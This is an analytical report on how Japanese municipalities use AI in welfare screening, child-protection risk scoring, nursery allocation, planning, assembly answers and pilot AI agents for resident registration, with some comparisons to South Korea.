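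The risk model and the calls do not award benefits. A household must apply, or agree to let an official apply for it, and the municipality decides the case in the name of its head. Even the smallest county already receives the national list without building or buying anything. The model probably works less well in the countryside. An elderly farmer who owns a house and pays the bills on time may still go without food or heating, and the arrears data won't show it.

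Kawasaki, a growing Japanese city of about 1.55 million, uses information about unpaid health insurance to time payment reminders, whereas in South Korea such arrears might lead to a welfare visit. According to 総務省, the city's AI learns from two years of calls to people in arrears and predicts the day and hour when each one is most likely to answer the phone. The rate at which staff reached people rose by 5.45%, and the city collected more of what it was owed. The city trained the AI only on health insurance data because there are limits on using personal information for other purposes.

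### Child protection

Japan's prefectures and some large cities run child guidance centres, which investigate reports of abuse. A centre can take a child away from home under "temporary protection", normally for up to two months. Staff may have to decide within hours, and a mistake can separate a child from a safe home or leave a child in danger.

Mie, a shrinking prefecture of about 1.7 million, began designing a standard risk assessment after two infants died in 2012. *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, a set of slides for other officials by 三重県児童相談センター, sets out the policy behind the assessment. Under this policy, the child's safety comes before the centre's relationship with the parents, and it is better to protect a child unnecessarily than to leave a child who needs protection at home. The assessment includes 15 signs that should make staff consider temporary protection, such as an injury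 or bruise above the neck or on the abdomen, or losing contact with the parent or child while the centre is working with the family.

Researchers at AIST, a national research institute, then used about 6,000 of Mie's cases to develop an AI system for the centres. A caseworker enters the assessment on a tablet, and the system compares it with past cases. It estimates how serious the abuse is, how likely it is to happen again, whether the child needs temporary protection and how long the case will last. All of Mie's centres began using it in July 2020.

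In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, a shrinking city of about 270,000 in Mie. The official review by 三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会 (2024), *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書*, concluded that AI had played almost no part in the centre's decision to leave her at home, although news reports gave the impression that the centre had done so because the AI had given her a "protection rate" of 39%. In February 2022 her nursery had reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears, and said that the girl had blamed her mother. Staff from the centre spoke to the mother at the front door and decided against temporary protection. The AI result normally appeared only the next day, and login records show no sign that the caseworker or the caseworker's managers looked at it on the day they decided.

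The figure was also more than a year old when the girl died. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025) of Osaka University reconstruct the case in *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* and explain that nobody had updated the figure because the centre had not managed to meet the family again. They argue that the news coverage made the AI a scapegoat and drew attention away from the people responsible for the decision.

Nor was 39% clearly a low score. It meant that staff had taken the child into protection in 39% of similar past cases. It did not mean that the girl had a 39% chance of being harmed. For a rough comparison, Japan's centres handled 214,843 abuse cases in fiscal 2022 and used temporary protection for abuse 29,860 times:

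29,860 ÷ 214,843 = 13.9%

The girl's figure was nearly three times this national average. The comparison is rough, because Mie may use temporary protection more readily than other prefectures, but it shows how easily people can misread the number. One manager might see 39% as a warning, while another might be reassured that 61% of similar children stayed at home.

A score based on past decisions also repeats their mistakes. Mie's two shelters had 35 places between them, and centres sometimes cannot protect a child because the shelter is full. If staff left children at home for lack of space, the system would later calculate a lower protection rate for similar children, even though they were in just as much danger.

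The information entered into the system was also poor. Mie Prefecture's review committee on child abuse deaths (三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会) found that staff had ticked "no" on the risk assessment for things they had not checked. Since the AI compares cases using answers from this form, it probably treated some unknown dangers as absent. An "unknown" box that counts against leaving the child at home would help prevent this.

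The list of 15 signs was arguably more useful than the percentage. Bruises on the girl's cheeks and ears matched one sign on the day of the nursery's report, and losing contact with the family later matched another. She stopped attending nursery in July 2022, and in August the nursery asked the centre to visit her at home. By December the centre knew she had been absent for almost five months, which was reason enough to check on her without a prediction, but it still did not send anyone.

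The committee nevertheless recommended improving the AI and using it more, and Mie's plan for preventing further deaths requires staff to check its risk estimate. This would make sense if the estimate arrived in time and staff knew what to do with it. The company that now supplies the system insists that it was designed to show results immediately, so the delay may be fixable. It is harder to establish how staff should use the estimate. Mie's governor said that no particular percentage determines whether the centre protects a child. This leaves room for judgement, but it also means that an official can check the estimate, as the plan requires, without letting it affect the decision.

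The national government tried to build its own risk tool from 2021, at a cost of about one billion yen. Staff would answer 91 questions about a case, and an AI trained on about 5,000 records would score the need for temporary protection and the risk of further abuse, each from 0 to 100. In fiscal 2024, ten local governments helped test the tool on 100 past cases. Senior staff at their child guidance centres compared the protection scores with their own view of each case.

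| Senior staff's view of the AI's score | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Too low | 41 |
| Too high | 13 |
| Range too wide to be useful | 8 |
| No such objection | 38 |

Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*, reported that the tool was wrong in about 60% of cases. But the test measured how often the AI disagreed with senior staff, who can also be wrong, not how often it failed to predict what later happened to the child. The disagreements are still worrying because scores that seemed too low were three times as common as scores that seemed too high, and a low score could lead staff to leave a child in danger.

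The design explains some of these results. Staff could record that a child had an injury but not how bad it was, so the AI could treat a small bruise and a large burn alike. The questions also left out important signs such as weight loss. In the Mie case, the girl had gained hardly any weight in about a year at nursery, and none of the agencies treated this as a warning. But adding questions would have made the form even longer for staff to fill in during an emergency.

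Japan's Children and Families Agency decided that the tool was not accurate enough to release and could lead to wrong decisions. Officially, it has postponed the tool and plans to develop a version that learns from written case notes. In the meantime, it is funding software that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls. Kishimoto and Kudo suggest that better records should perhaps have come first. In a 2020 survey, more than nine in ten responding centres did not analyse the data they already had.

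A small town would not run this kind of risk tool, because it has no child guidance centre. The centre decides on temporary protection, and since June 2025 a judge has had to review that decision too. The centre must ask for a warrant beforehand or within seven days, unless the parents agree or another exception applies (PwC Consulting, 2026, *児童相談所の業務実施体制に関する調査研究*). The town's job is to notice problems through its nurseries, schools and health checks and to keep the other agencies informed. Tsu did not keep a single list to track the progress of cases the centre was not involved in, though a village could make one in a spreadsheet.

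Scoring has worked better in care for older people. Since 2000, every Japanese municipality has used a computer to help decide how much care residents can receive under long-term care insurance. An assessor completes a standard questionnaire, now 74 items long, and software estimates how many minutes of care the person needs each day and converts the estimate into a provisional care level. A panel of health and welfare experts then reviews the level alongside a doctor's opinion and the assessor's notes, and can change it before the municipality issues its decision. Small villages often share a panel with their neighbours. Mistakes still matter, but the panel reviews every case, and residents can ask for a new assessment.

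### Nursery places

AI comes closest to making a welfare decision in Saitama City, which has about 1.35 million people and is growing. Several thousand children apply for nursery places there each year, and officials used to spend about 1,500 hours matching them to nurseries. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, rule-based AI now does the matching in tens of minutes.

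Japanese cities usually give each child points for the family's circumstances, such as the parents' working hours or whether a parent is raising the child alone. Families also rank the nurseries they want. The basic principle of matching is that a child should not lose a place to another child with fewer points. In an example much simpler than Saitama's own rules, two nurseries, Sakura and Midori, have one place each.

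| Child | Points | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoi | 42 | Sakura | Midori |
| Ren | 40 | Sakura | Midori |
| Yui | 38 | Midori | None |

The software starts with Aoi, who has the most points and gets a place at Sakura. Ren also wanted Sakura, but it is now full, so he goes to Midori. Yui does not get a place.

Now suppose the city gives five extra points to the children of nursery workers, a priority that some cities use to keep their nurseries staffed. Yui's mother works in a nursery, so Yui now has 43 points and gets the place at Midori. Aoi still goes to Sakura, and Ren no longer gets a place. The software followed the same procedure both times, and the result changed because people at city hall changed the priorities.

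With only three children, an official could do all this in a minute. Brothers and sisters make the problem much harder. Return to the original points, but suppose that Aoi and Yui are sisters and their parents will accept places only if both girls get one. There are now three steps, and they go round in a circle:

1. The software gives Sakura to Aoi and Midori to Yui. But Ren has more points than Yui, so he has a better claim to Midori.
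2. Ren takes Midori. Yui has no place, so the parents turn down Aoi's as well. Sakura is now free, and Ren moves there because it was his first choice.
3. Midori is now empty, so Yui could go there. Aoi has more points than Ren and has a better claim to Sakura. The sisters take both places, which leads back to the first step.

No arrangement satisfies every claim, so the city needs another rule. If it ranks the sisters by the higher of their two scores, they get both places and Ren gets no place. If it uses the lower score, Ren goes to Sakura, the sisters stay at home and Midori has an empty place. Software can apply either rule to thousands of children, but it cannot determine which is fairer. Officials in Saitama had handled such complications by trial and error, and the developers had to turn that practice into explicit rules.

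This makes nursery matching easier to check than a child protection score. If Ren's parents complain, an official can look up who got the place at Sakura and compare the points. It is much harder to check that the whole allocation is the best possible one, but the city can test for obvious violations of its rules. Errors are more likely to come from the information that people enter. If an official gives Ren two points too few because of a missing work certificate, the software will use the wrong score.

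The city still decides who gets a place and notifies each family, and the matching is formally preparation for that decision. An official approves the results, but nobody could realistically reconsider thousands of placements one by one, so in practice the matching determines the outcome for almost every family, using priorities the city has chosen. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) study group that no public body it surveyed used AI directly in an administrative disposition. The city can at least meet its duty to give reasons more easily than it could with a statistical prediction, because it can cite the rule and the points.

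A small town could run this software, but most would have little reason to. Assuming 5,000 children applied in Saitama, matching them by hand took 18 minutes per child. At that rate, a town with 30 applicants would spend nine hours a year on matching, and probably less because fewer children compete for each place. Many depopulating towns have more nursery places than children, so their harder decision is which nursery to close.

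## Does AI shape local plans, budgets and council debates?

Some municipalities now use generative AI in collective decisions, such as whether to close a nursery. Officials use it when they gather opinions, draft a proposal and defend that proposal in the assembly, but the assembly votes without it.

Nishiawakura, a shrinking mountain village of about 1,300 people in Okayama Prefecture, spent ten months preparing its long-term plan for 2021. According to the village's record, the process began with a questionnaire in August 2020, followed by five workshops for residents. Officials then drafted the text over the winter. An advisory council of local figures reviewed it from March, and residents had two weeks to comment. The main choices were already in the draft when the assembly passed the plan on 24 June 2021.

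### Gathering opinions

Nishiawakura wrote a second plan, for April 2026 to March 2031. By the village's own figures, its population had fallen by a tenth in five years, from 1,416 to 1,267. According to the finished plan, *西粟倉村第６次総合振興計画（後期）* (2026), staff held meetings in all 12 districts and received 1,474 comments through these and other consultations, from 136 people, or about one resident in ten.

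In Nishiawakura, generative AI processed residents' workshop comments and set out trends in each policy field and the village's strengths and weaknesses. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the village used this output as a starting point for discussion. The ministry does not say which plan this was for, but the new one seems likely, since it contains summaries of this kind. Residents like the clean water, the stars and the easy access to cities, but complain that there is no high school, hardly anywhere to shop and no way to live without a car. The plan's foreword says that staff wrote the plan without hiring a contractor and thanks residents for their help, but does not mention AI.

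The summary of weaknesses looks accurate on the main points. In the village's annual questionnaire, only 1.9% of residents were satisfied with travel to high school and 6.7% with local shopping, the two lowest scores. But the summary leaves out some criticism of the village's own policies. Some residents worried that local businesses depended on subsidies, and others that only certain people had contact with outside companies. The plan prints both remarks later, under the relevant policies.

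An official could read all 1,474 comments in about eight hours, at 20 seconds each. Sorting them would take longer, but the village probably saved days rather than weeks. The choice of themes matters more than the time saved, because people at a meeting tend to discuss what is on the sheet in front of them.

The plan's main target is 1,000 residents in 2050. A national projection gives 1,040, but the village's own calculation, based on recent migration, gives 817. To reach the target, the village needs a net gain of three men in their twenties and thirties each year and no net loss of women. In March 2026 a resident asked why the village had chosen 1,000, and what it could do with 1,000 people that it could not do with 817. The village's published replies show that officials added an explanation to the plan. After another comment, they rewrote the forestry policy to put local firms at its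 centre. Only seven people commented on the draft, making 21 points. Officials can answer that many individually, whereas a summary of common themes could easily have left out a question that only one person asked.

Larger places have more to gain from automatic sorting. Beppu, a slowly shrinking city of about 113,000 people in Ōita Prefecture, received about 2,600 free-text answers to a residents' survey. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that sorting them would have taken one official two weeks, and that generative AI and robotic process automation cut this to about two days.

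Japanese officials call a more elaborate version of this "broad listening". The AI lab of Hiroshima, a shrinking prefecture of about 2.7 million people, includes a chapter on it by 江盛, 大島 and colleagues in its annual report, *2025 年度 AI ラボ年次報告書*. In the usual method, a language model first splits each comment into separate opinions. Software then turns each opinion into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the opinions whose numbers are close. Finally, the language model names and briefly summarizes each group.

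When software groups residents' opinions by topic, someone has to choose the number of groups. With five groups, a complaint about one cancelled bus may be lost under "transport", while with fifty it may have its own group. A group's size shows how many opinions the software put there, not how many residents agree, because one person can send a hundred comments, and AI makes this easier. A single comment can still matter, since the only one about a ramp may come from the only villager who uses a wheelchair.

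Some officials also use AI to simulate residents. Mastumoto, in *Report of Group A*, describes an interview with a Japanese local government whose name and size the report withholds. Its staff use AI to create personas of different types of citizens and ask how each might react to an idea. They do not base policy directly on the answers, because the AI's training data is limited. Instead, they rely on surveys and online monitoring of real citizens, along with their own judgement. Kobe, a shrinking city of about 1.5 million, similarly uses imagined readers to plan its newsletter.

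This caution is sensible, especially for small towns, because an official in a village of 1,000 can phone a farmer directly. A model trained on text from all over Japan can probably give a plausible impression of a retired farmer, but it lacks local information, such as the fact that farmers in one valley stopped speaking to the town hall after a dispute over a dam.

Higashikagura, a Hokkaidō town with a roughly stable population of about 10,000, gave the AI to residents instead. 谷口 and 竹中 (2025), writing for the think tank NIRA, studied a workshop there in which young residents, mainly junior high school pupils, discussed the town in 2050. At first they mostly raised everyday problems. After questioning ChatGPT, they began to combine its answers with their own ideas and propose policies for the future. The researchers suggest that AI can represent absent people, such as future residents,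 and that its answers are not softened out of deference to those present. They also warn of false information and political bias, and want people to lead the discussion. It is hard to tell from one workshop whether a good human facilitator would have done as well.

### Drafting plans, bylaws and budgets

総務省's annual survey of AI in local government, which counts responses rather than municipalities, shows how quickly AI has entered the drafting stage.

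| Use of generative AI | December 2023 | December 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting answers to expected assembly questions | 145 | 602 | 1,085 |
| Drafting plans | 117 | 385 | 731 |
| Drafting bylaws | 33 | 167 | 416 |

Some of these "plans" may be modest. The ministry's example of time saved on plans and project proposals comes from Toyokawa, a city of about 186,000 with a roughly stable population. Staff there use AI to research and propose feature articles for the city magazine, which is useful but not binding work, and expect to save 288 hours a year.

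Bylaws are binding, but municipalities have little choice about what many of them say. When a national law changes, ministries often send out a model text, and hundreds of municipalities adapt it. AI can help a village with no lawyer find every clause that needs changing. Using AI for a bylaw the village has thought up itself, such as a charge on second homes, is riskier because there is no model text to compare the draft with.

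The survey has no category for budgets. AI probably influences them mainly through project proposals, which appeared in 997 responses, because a section that wants money must describe the project to the finance section. The planning department of San'yō-Onoda, a shrinking city of about 60,000 in Yamaguchi Prefecture, uses AI to write project outlines. Nishiawakura uses it to analyse progress towards targets, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' AI guidebook for local governments. Both uses could affect spending, since a well-written proposal is easier to approve and a project that misses its targets is easier to cut. Officials still allocate the money, and the assembly votes on the budget.

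In April 2023 the governor of Tottori, a shrinking prefecture of about 530,000 people, banned staff from using ChatGPT for assembly answers, budgets and policymaking, arguing that people should do such work. A year later a Tottori study group on technology and democracy published ethical principles under the slogan of a human-led digital society. By October 2025 every prefecture, including Tottori, had introduced generative AI, and drafting assembly answers had become one of its three most common uses across the country.

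A plan can also include AI-made work even if the town hall doesn't use AI. In 2015 Japan's national government asked municipalities for strategies against depopulation, and about three-quarters of those that answered a later survey had hired outside firms to help. A consultant can now draft such a strategy with AI. In its account of Nishiawakura, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) expects officials to spend more time judging AI-made work from private partners, even if they never use AI themselves. The village avoided this by writing its own plan in-house, but many small towns hire consultants because they have nobody to write one.

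### Questions and answers in the assembly

Members of Japanese assemblies usually submit their main questions several days in advance. The responsible section drafts an answer, senior officials revise it, and the mayor or a department head reads it out. The member can then ask follow-up questions. An answer puts the mayor's position on the record, and members can hold the mayor to it later, although it is not legally binding as a bylaw is.

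One Japanese city of about 58,000 people uses AI for up to 96% of more than 150 assembly questions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) gives this figure without naming the city, but it is probably Hyūga, a shrinking city in Miyazaki Prefecture that has about that many people and is on the ministry's list of examples. The AI draws on the city's previous answers, and the city reports that staff now work fewer late nights.

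The 96% includes questions for which AI only helped prepare background material, so it is not the share of the mayor's words that AI wrote. A working group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications heard about a local government that used AI-written text in about half of its mayor's answers, which is closer to a measure of that share. Officials there still chose which text to keep.

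Searching old answers helps officials avoid contradicting themselves. Two bureaus of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, which serves a growing population of about 14 million, have asked companies for a tool that would take a draft question and return past answers and a draft reply. Staff there spend a lot of time checking each answer against a record that grows every year. But relying on past answers makes the old position the default. If a town refused to run a school bus in 2023 because it had no driver, the AI may draft another refusal in 2026 even though a driver has since moved in.

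Assembly members can use the same technology. Hamada is a shrinking city of about 50,000 in Shimane Prefecture. In a training report on the city assembly's website (浜田市, 2024), the writer, apparently a member, describes asking ChatGPT what was wrong with Hamada's depopulation policy. The response listed hard-to-measure results, limited money, differences between districts and the departure of young people. These points are reasonable but would apply to almost any town in rural Japan. A better question would mention a particular programme, what it cost and how many people stayed because of it.

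If council members wrote their questions with AI and officials wrote the answers with it, the number of questions might rise, because a member who used to need an evening to write one could produce ten in a few minutes. If AI cut the staff time for each answer from two hours to one, but members asked twice as many questions, the staff would save no time. The prepared part of the debate could also become two people reading out text that neither has thought about much.

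AI could make small assemblies better at questioning the mayor. A town assembly's office often has only two or three staff, while the mayor can call on the whole town hall staff. A member with a day job could use AI to compare the town's water charges with those of its neighbours, or to find a promise in five years of minutes. The mayor's staff can already do this work, so AI would help the assembly more. Follow-up questions would then be the most useful part of the debate, because the mayor has to answer them without a script.

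AI can also help assemblies by saving staff time. Hamada's assembly office has used a free AI service to draft committee minutes since July 2025. Work that took more than two days now takes about half a day, and the office wants to use the saved time to help members with policy. If it does, members may gain more from that help than from having AI write their questions. The office has also trained members to use generative AI.

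### Simulating a town's future

A long-term plan depends on assumptions about what will happen to a place. Hitachi, the engineering company, and researchers at Kyoto University built a system that explores thousands of possible futures. They published the first results, for Japan as a whole, in September 2017. It is conventional AI and predates ChatGPT by five years. It works roughly as follows:

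1. People choose the variables. The national model had 149, covering matters such as population, public finances, jobs and the environment.
2. They decide which variables affect each other, and estimate how strongly and with how much uncertainty.
3. Software runs the model forward again and again, varying the uncertain parts. The national study produced about 20,000 futures up to 2052.
4. The software groups similar futures together. The national study had 23 groups.
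5. It looks for the points in time at which the groups separate, and for the variables that push a future into one group or another.
6. People decide which group they prefer and which policies might lead there.

In a much simpler, invented example, a town has 100 pupils who travel by bus, and the bus company will end the service if there are fewer than 80. If the number of pupils falls by 4% a year, it drops to 78 in the sixth year and the service ends, but if it falls by only 1% a year, there are still 82 pupils after twenty years. Suppose families also start to leave faster once the bus has gone. The simulated futures then split into those where the town keeps the bus and those where it loses it, and in the worse cases the town has about five years to act. The software finds this split only because a person put the bus and the threshold of 80 into the model.

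The national study found that Japan would reach a fork eight to ten years later, in about 2025 to 2027, after which people would either concentrate in cities or spread more evenly across the regions. The researchers preferred the more even spread, which looked better for population, inequality, health and happiness. Yoshinori Hiroi, the Kyoto University scholar who led the university's side of the work, had argued for a less centralised society for years. The team that chose the variables also judged the outcomes. That does not make the result wrong, but a team with different assumptions could test it better than another 20,000 runs of the same model. If the fork exists, it is happening about now, and there is no obvious way to observe it.

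Several local governments have since used versions of the model for their own areas. They include the prefectures of Nagano (about 2 million people) and Hyōgo (about 5.3 million), and the cities of Fukuyama in Hiroshima Prefecture (about 450,000) and Maniwa in Okayama Prefecture (about 42,000). All four are losing population. The governments considered the results when discussing long-term policy, but the effect is hard to establish because they also consulted experts and residents as usual, and none of them wrote a second plan without the model for comparison.

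The model's main benefit may be that officials have to write down what they think causes what. If the transport section believes that buses keep families in town and the finance section does not, they have to discuss it before the software can run. A town could do much of this on paper, without the software.

Chance also affects the results more in a very small place. Nishiawakura's net migration of women in their twenties and thirties ranged from a gain of six in 2019 to a loss of eight in 2021. Two or three families can decide whether the village has a good or bad future, and their arrival can't be predicted whichever variables are chosen.

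### Empty seats and AI candidates

Assemblies must pass plans and budgets, but many small Japanese towns struggle to fill the seats. In the April 2023 local elections, about 30% of the town and village assembly seats up for election went to unopposed candidates. Twenty towns and villages had fewer candidates than seats. More than half of the elections for town and village mayors were also uncontested, so voters there could not reject the mayor's plans at the ballot box.

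A shortage of willing candidates explains uncontested elections much better in Japanese villages than in South Korean counties. About 500 candidates won without a vote in South Korea's 2022 local elections, compared with 89 in 2018. The 2022 group included six municipal heads, among them those of Haenam and Boseong, shrinking counties of about 65,000 and 38,000 people in South Jeolla Province. One party dominates this region, so its nomination can matter more than the election. In many two-seat districts elsewhere, the two main parties each put up one candidate, and both win.

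In 2017, Ōkawa, a shrinking village of about 400 people in Kōchi Prefecture, considered replacing its assembly with a meeting of all its voters, which Japanese law allows towns and villages to do. The mayor announced in June that he would look into the idea because the village might not find enough candidates for its six assembly seats. He had suspended it by September. About half the voters would have had to attend for the meeting to be valid, which is difficult in a mountain village with many elderly people. The only known case under the present law was in the 1950s, on a tiny island south of Tokyo. Ōkawa instead clarified which outside jobs assembly members could hold, and its 2019 election had seven candidates for the six seats.

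AI would not have solved Ōkawa's problem. It could have summarised the papers and written the minutes, but not brought elderly voters down the mountain or supplied enough people. It might make an assembly seat less work for someone with another job, but it cannot do much about the low pay or the rules that stop people whose business depends on town contracts from standing.

No municipality in Japan or South Korea has given AI a vote. The "AI candidates" in the news have been people, because only a person can stand for election. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a Tokyo suburb with a roughly stable population of about 148,000. His posters showed a robot, and he promised to use AI to analyse the city's budget and residents' petitions. He came last of three candidates, with about 4,000 votes (9%).

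The Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, announced in September 2025 that its new leader would be an AI. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, had stepped down after the party failed to win a seat in either the Tokyo assembly or the upper house of parliament. He was a former mayor of Akitakata, a shrinking city of about 26,000 in Hiroshima Prefecture. A doctoral student who researches AI became the nominal leader and described himself as the AI's assistant. He said the AI would not dictate members' political activities but would help decide how to distribute the party's resources. The announcement drew publicity, but the AI had no public decisions to make because the party held no seats.

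South Korean campaigns have mostly used AI to imitate human candidates. In the 2022 presidential election, Yoon Suk-yeol's team made "AI Yoon", a video double that answered voters' questions with scripts written by his staff. Before the local elections a few months later, a video circulated in which the double appeared to support a candidate for head of Namhae, a shrinking county of about 42,000 on the south coast, although Yoon was by then president and had to stay neutral. The candidate lost. Since January 2024, South Korea has banned campaigning with realistic AI-generated video, images and sound in the 90 days before an election.

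## What changes when AI agents carry out procedures themselves?

Officials decide what to do with the output of most of the AI that town halls use. An AI agent could take that step itself. A mistake might then be a wrong entry in the resident register rather than an awkward sentence in a draft. Japanese municipalities use that register to compile the electoral roll.

In July 2026 Japan's interior ministry set up a study group on what it calls "AI transformation" in local government. The group first met on 9 July and met again in September. Its outline, *地方自治体におけるAIトランスフォーメーションに関する研究会（自治体AX研究会）* (総務省, 2026), provides for five meetings and an interim report by March 2027, the end of fiscal 2026. The final report should follow around summer 2027, according to Jiji Press. Under the group's terms of reference, meetings are normally closed so that members can speak frankly, but the ministry publishes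 the papers and a summary afterwards. Officials from the two pilot cities, Hamamatsu and Kobe, spoke at the first meeting. The national association of towns and villages attended as an observer.

### Fixed steps or its own steps

The group's papers distinguish workflow agents, which follow steps people set in advance, from autonomous agents, which do not. Japan's interior ministry thinks workflow agents suit established routines such as processing applications. It sees autonomous agents as more useful for work that involves several departments, provided officials approve and monitor what they do.

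The ministry acknowledges that agents could be sorted in other ways, such as by whether they have the power to carry out an action. That difference can matter more than who chose the steps. In the ministry's example of a workflow agent, an official requests the paperwork for a business trip. One agent plans the journey and calculates the cost, and the official checks the result. A second agent compares the trip with the travel rules. A third checks whether the budget can cover the trip and, if so, approves it without further human review. An autonomous agent that could only write drafts would have less power than this workflow agent.

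### A resident moves in

The study group's main example is a resident who moves in from another municipality. In the ministry's outline, registration now has six steps:

1. The resident hands in a notification at the counter.
2. An official checks the contents, such as the names, the two addresses and the date of the move.
3. The official checks the resident's identity.
4. The official accepts the notification.
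5. The official enters the new details in the resident registration system.
6. The municipality notifies the one the resident has left.

Registration is often the quickest part of the visit. Memuro, a slowly shrinking Hokkaidō town of 17,517 people, tested its own counter with a made-up family of five and a dog. The father was self-employed, the mother was pregnant and had a disability certificate, and the children were at high school, primary school and nursery. The family also wanted public housing and a direct debit for water. The town's mayor told a national advisory council that the visit took 2 hours 18 minutes and involved 11 officials from eight sections. Japan's interior ministry included the mayor's presentation in the study group's September papers. The family had to write names 55 times. Each section needed only one or two forms, so none had noticed a problem.

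A workflow agent could take over part of this. It would check the notification for missing documents, compare it with the rules and prepare it for approval. Once an official accepted it, the agent could update the register and the other sections' records in a set order. If a case did not fit the script, such as a child moving in with a grandparent, the agent would stop and call an official.

With an autonomous agent, the resident would type in the new address and ask for help with everything connected to the move. The agent would work out which procedures the family needs, put them in order, operate the systems and report back when it had finished. The order matters because a municipality pays child allowance only to families who live there. It also matters that the agent misses no procedure, because parents who apply too late after a move can lose a month's allowance.

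The main difference is that a workflow agent follows decisions people made in advance about what a family needs, whereas an autonomous agent works this out for each household. Some choices belong to the family, which must register its new address but can decide whether to apply for public housing or a nursery place. A request for "everything connected to the move" does not specify which of these the parents want. The study group plans to consider how officials could approve and monitor an agent's tasks so that it does not carry out unnecessary ones.

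Towns can remove much of the inconvenience without an agent. Memuro simplified its forms, and counter staff with no engineering background used generative AI to build software that fills in residents' details. The same family would now write names 20 times. The software reads a daily copy of the town's resident data and never changes the original.

To register a resident's move, an AI agent would have to change the municipality's records, and most municipal systems make that difficult. Kobe, a shrinking city of about 1.5 million, explains in a September 2026 paper on its use of AI that the standard systems for registration, tax and welfare mostly exchange data as files. They generally lack an application programming interface (API), which lets other software give a system instructions. Without one, a municipality has to pay for custom work each time it wants an agent to operate a system.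 Robotic process automation can work without an API by imitating an official's clicks, but it tends to fail when the screen layout changes.

The records are also on a closed network, where municipalities cannot simply use an outside AI service. The supplier Hitachi Systems tested generative AI on this kind of network in fiscal 2025 with Nara, a shrinking city of about 350,000, and found it useful, according to Mynavi News' *日立システムズ、自治体向けAIサービスを2027年に提供* (2026). In October 2026, the company began another trial in Narashino, whose population of about 175,000 is roughly stable.

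The law also limits what an agent can do. Japanese residents can report moving out online, but they still have to visit the new municipality in person. An agent could prepare everything before the visit and finish the rest afterwards. This would save an elderly couple an hour at the counter, but they would still have to drive to the town hall.

### What the pilots test

The ministry chose Hamamatsu, a shrinking city of about 780,000, for its pilot on resident registration, and Kobe for one on public assistance. News reports in July described AI that would check residents' forms for gaps and mistakes. By September the ministry had settled on narrower tests, neither of which uses an agent to carry out a procedure.

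At the first meeting, the Hamamatsu representative said that entries are rarely missing at its counters, because the city is already replacing handwritten forms. AI might be more useful for finding out exactly what a resident wants and recording it correctly. The city had also reorganised this work before the pilot, and robotic process automation does much of the back-office data entry and checking.

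What remains is a large difference between fast and slow staff when they check identity, question the resident, work out which procedures apply and prepare the forms. The pilot tests whether unwritten knowledge explains part of this gap:

1. The project team interviews two counter officials who are thought to have such knowledge, and observes the counter in one ward.
2. It turns what it learns into a structured map of procedures, conditions, exceptions and common pitfalls.
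3. It gives the map to a language model that runs locally, without an outside AI service.
4. Staff use the model on mock cases, and the team looks at whether it narrows the gap in handling time.

This could be valuable to a small town, where one person may know all the exceptions and be about to retire. But two officials cannot supply every exception, and people who write mock cases tend to include the difficulties they already know about. The handling times should show whether slower staff get faster. To find out whether they also choose the right procedures, the team would need to compare their choices with those of an experienced official.

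In its July papers for Kobe, the ministry suggested uses for AI at many points in a public assistance application. The September plan divides the application into five stages: preparation, interview, investigation, follow-up, and decision and notice. Only the interview gets a live test, in which AI transcribes and summarises the conversation for the record. The project team will study the other stages on paper. The ministry chose record-writing because it takes a lot of staff time and the saving is easy to measure, which is sensible for a first test. But Chiba Prefecture and its cities had already tried this use, so the Kobe test will add little to what is known about agents.

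Osaka City, which has about 2.8 million people and is not losing population, has come closer. It tested a workflow agent on its own staff's commuting notifications, which employers in Japan use to set commuting allowances. According to the ministry, the trial showed that filing and reviewing a notification could take up to about 40% less time. Osaka plans to apply what it learned to a trial this fiscal year on reviewing online applications.

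The 40% is a possible maximum, so the average saving may be much smaller. The task is also unusually easy to automate, because the routes and fares are public, the rules are the city's own, and an employee who receives the wrong allowance will probably notice. Even the full saving would hardly matter in a small town. If 40 of Memuro's 195 staff filed a notification each year and each notification took half an hour, an agent that saved 40% of that time would free eight hours a year.

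In another of the ministry's examples, Kyoto Prefecture, whose population of about 2.5 million is shrinking, is testing agents that check invoices. The ministry's only example of an autonomous agent already in use comes from a private company, SHIFT, which uses AI to process expense claims. The ministry's papers describe none in use in a Japanese municipality of any size.

Smaller municipalities may be able to test agents from 2027. The ministry has requested 720 million yen in fiscal 2027 for a programme that would run until fiscal 2029. It would test agents and other AI in municipalities of different population sizes, on the twenty standardised tasks and on internal administration. Even if the request is approved, the first pilots could start only a few months before the study group is expected to finish, around summer 2027, so the group will probably have to write its advice on agents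 before any small town has tried them.

### Reusing the pieces elsewhere

A village cannot copy Kobe's public assistance project as a whole, since in most cases its prefecture decides public assistance. It may still be able to use parts of it. The ministry therefore wants to split each procedure into small tasks, find out which kind of AI suits each task, and use the same component wherever that task occurs. Its provisional map for four services includes these uses:

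| Task | Moving in | Public assistance | Long-term care insurance | Child allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the documents | Find gaps and missing attachments | The same, plus a summary of the interview | Find gaps in documents from doctors and others | Find gaps and missing attachments |
| Assess the case | Automatic assessment | First screening, then an official | First screening, then an official | First screening of entitlement and amount, then an official |
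| Tell the resident | Write the notice of acceptance | Write the decision notice | Write the decision notice | Write the decision notice |

The ministry sorts the components into three groups. Every service could share some of them unchanged, such as a tool that compares a resident's face with the photograph on an identity card. Others would be the same application with different rules for each service. Those in the last group would each be specific to one service and leave the final decision to a person. Small components are also easier to test than an agent that does everything at once. A town can test the document check, for example, by running it on 100 old applications with known gaps.

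The map makes services look more alike than they are. Hamamatsu warned the study group that municipalities check identity differently and that its own method may not be standard. Memuro found a similar problem when it considered how neighbouring municipalities might use its software. The resident register follows a national format, but the town also relies on its own lists, such as who has a disability certificate and who has borrowed an emergency radio. Each municipality keeps and updates these lists differently, so someone in each town would have to adapt the software.

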